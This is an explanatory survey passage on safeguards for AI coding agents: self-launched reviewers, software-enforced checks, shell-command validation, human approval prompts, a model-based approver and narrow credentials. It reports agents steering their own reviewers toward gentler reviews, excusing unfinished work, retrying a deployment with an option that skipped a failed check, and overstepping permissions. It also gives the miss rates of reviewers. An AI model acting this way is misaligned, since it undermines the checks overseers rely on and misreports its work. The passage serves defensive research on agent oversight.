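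Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. They could also explain away the findings, for example by calling a missing part a documented limitation, and such excuses often satisfied AI reviewers. Greenblatt therefore added a separate planning agent that reviewed the finished work and created a new task for anything missing. The complete set-up mostly dealt with the unfinished work, but it made projects slower and more bloated, and the agents still fooled their reviewers to some extent.

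The two accounts probably differ mostly because the tasks were different. A reviewer that can run a program and produce a failing case does not have to trust the agent's description. Greenblatt's tasks often could not be checked this way, so the reviewer had to rely more on what the agent had written.

Zhang and colleagues found mixed results on whether hiding the agent's account from the reviewer helps. Two of their designs gave the reviewer the full session record as well as the changes. These designs did better on Terminal-Bench and worse on the visual tasks, with no consistent difference on SWE-bench. Their reviewers cost 29% to 43% more on the two coding benchmarks. The session record contains test results as well as the agent's claims, so it can help or mislead a reviewer.

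### Checks that software enforces

Software can block the agent's next step until a check has run. In the like-button task, the harness could record every edit and test run, and hold back the final report unless the tests had passed since the last edit. The agent could not get past this gate by falsely claiming that the tests had passed, though it could still get past if the tests were weak. The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose deployment command failed a preliminary check, and which then tried again with an option that skipped the check.

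*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested enforced checks in a very small pilot. An agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model had to answer questions that required four linked facts, and the software rejected answers that were empty, of the wrong type or based on a tool error. If the agent used up its retries, it had to decline the question. Without these checks, the agent produced no answers in ten runs, but with them it answered correctly in eight of ten and declined in the other two.

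The pilot used only five questions, and the second set of runs with the checks exactly repeated the first, so the eight correct runs came from four questions. The version with checks also stopped the agent from repeating the same action, which the plain agent had often done until it ran out of steps. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this safeguard alone may have prevented most of the failures. The pilot therefore suggests that a little ordinary software can keep a weak agent from getting stuck, but it does not show that verification caused the improvement.

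Software can check each shell command before it runs. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests whether the command's syntax is correct, whether the program exists and whether its documentation lists the options used. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, these checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the invalid commands. All the false alarms came from the options check, usually because it had failed to extract a real option from the program's help text. A variant that ignores the most ambiguous options lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.0% and caught just as many invalid commands.

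Each check takes about 2.5 milliseconds once the software has read a program's documentation, so the main drawback is false alarms. Four-fifths of the commands in the benchmark were invalid, which is unlikely in real work. If only 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the original version would catch about 19 of them but also flag 98 valid ones. Althoubi recommends that the software block commands only for bad syntax or a missing program, and warn about suspicious options.

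A valid command can still be the wrong one. Althoubi's checks don't test whether a command does what the user wants, so they would have passed a correctly written command to delete a home folder. The request that deleted PocketOS's data was also valid. Many invalid commands would have failed harmlessly with an error message anyway.

File edits are a clearer example of how checking beforehand can help. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and someone has since added a line above them, the software replaces the wrong lines and reports no error. In Althoubi's tests, such edits corrupted 99.1% of the files when the lines had shifted by one. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place, as long as the software refused ambiguous matches.

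### Approvals that nobody reads

When the harness holds an action until a person approves it, the agent cannot skip confirmation, but the person can approve the request without reading it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate how careful they are, so the true share who read requests carefully is probably lower. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of the 16 participants read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

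Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this figure does not prove that people approve without reading. The experiment in which testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands is stronger evidence that they do. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, however, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few larger decisions.

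*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones, and 35% of these participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but the approval rate was still 32% with that action excluded.

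Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Overall, 60% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when participants decided on each action. No real money or data was at stake in either group, which may have made people more willing to approve.

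Better approval prompts may help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and uninformative prompts in 31. For instance, a prompt may show a routine-looking command that starts a script, but not what the script will do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested language models as approvers and found that an agent's justifications made them more likely to approve its actions. A description generated from the action's effect largely removed this influence, even when the agent's text was still shown. The result may not apply to human approvers.

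Developers can also have agents ask for fewer approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Cognition's Devin does this and asks for another review of the finished code. In the like-button task, the user could approve the whole design at once. If the agent later decided to delete the old column, it would still need to ask separately, because the plan would not have mentioned the deletion.

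### A model as the approver

Claude Code's automatic reviewer replaces most permission prompts. According to Anthropic, the software allows file reads and edits within the project without review. A quick filter screens other actions, such as shell commands, and the reviewer model reasons carefully only about those the filter flags as suspicious. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

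In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user, or ends the session if nobody is there to answer.

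The 17% comes from so few cases that two more misses would raise it to about 21%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, partly because the reviewer does not check file edits within the project. An agent can sometimes do the same damage by editing a file as by running a command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

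### Delayed deletion and narrow credentials

Two further safeguards work even if the agent, the reviewer and the user all miss the danger. One is delayed deletion, in which the service hides the data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period. Railway now waits 48 hours. If users notice 95% of harmful deletions within the waiting period, the expected loss in the earlier example falls from $1,000 to $50, without anyone having to confirm the deletion beforehand.

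Delayed deletion requires the service to store data for longer, and users sometimes need to delete something immediately, such as leaked personal information. If the agent's token also allows immediate deletion, the agent can bypass the delay, so that option should require a separate login. The delay also can't reverse an email or a payment that has already gone out.

A narrow credential, such as a token that works only in staging, limits what the agent can do. *Options, Not Clicks* applies the same idea to approvals, so that "Always Allow" can cover a particular folder, for example, instead of everything a tool can do. With this design, participants granted limited permissions about 3.5 times as often as they did with the standard prompts.

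Narrow credentials take time to set up, and ones that are too narrow stop the agent from doing legitimate work. They also fail if the agent can find or create broader ones. At Anthropic, an employee asked an agent to arrange read-only access to billing data, and the automatic reviewer blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full control of the account. A person should therefore choose the agent's credentials and keep any broader ones where the agent cannot read them.
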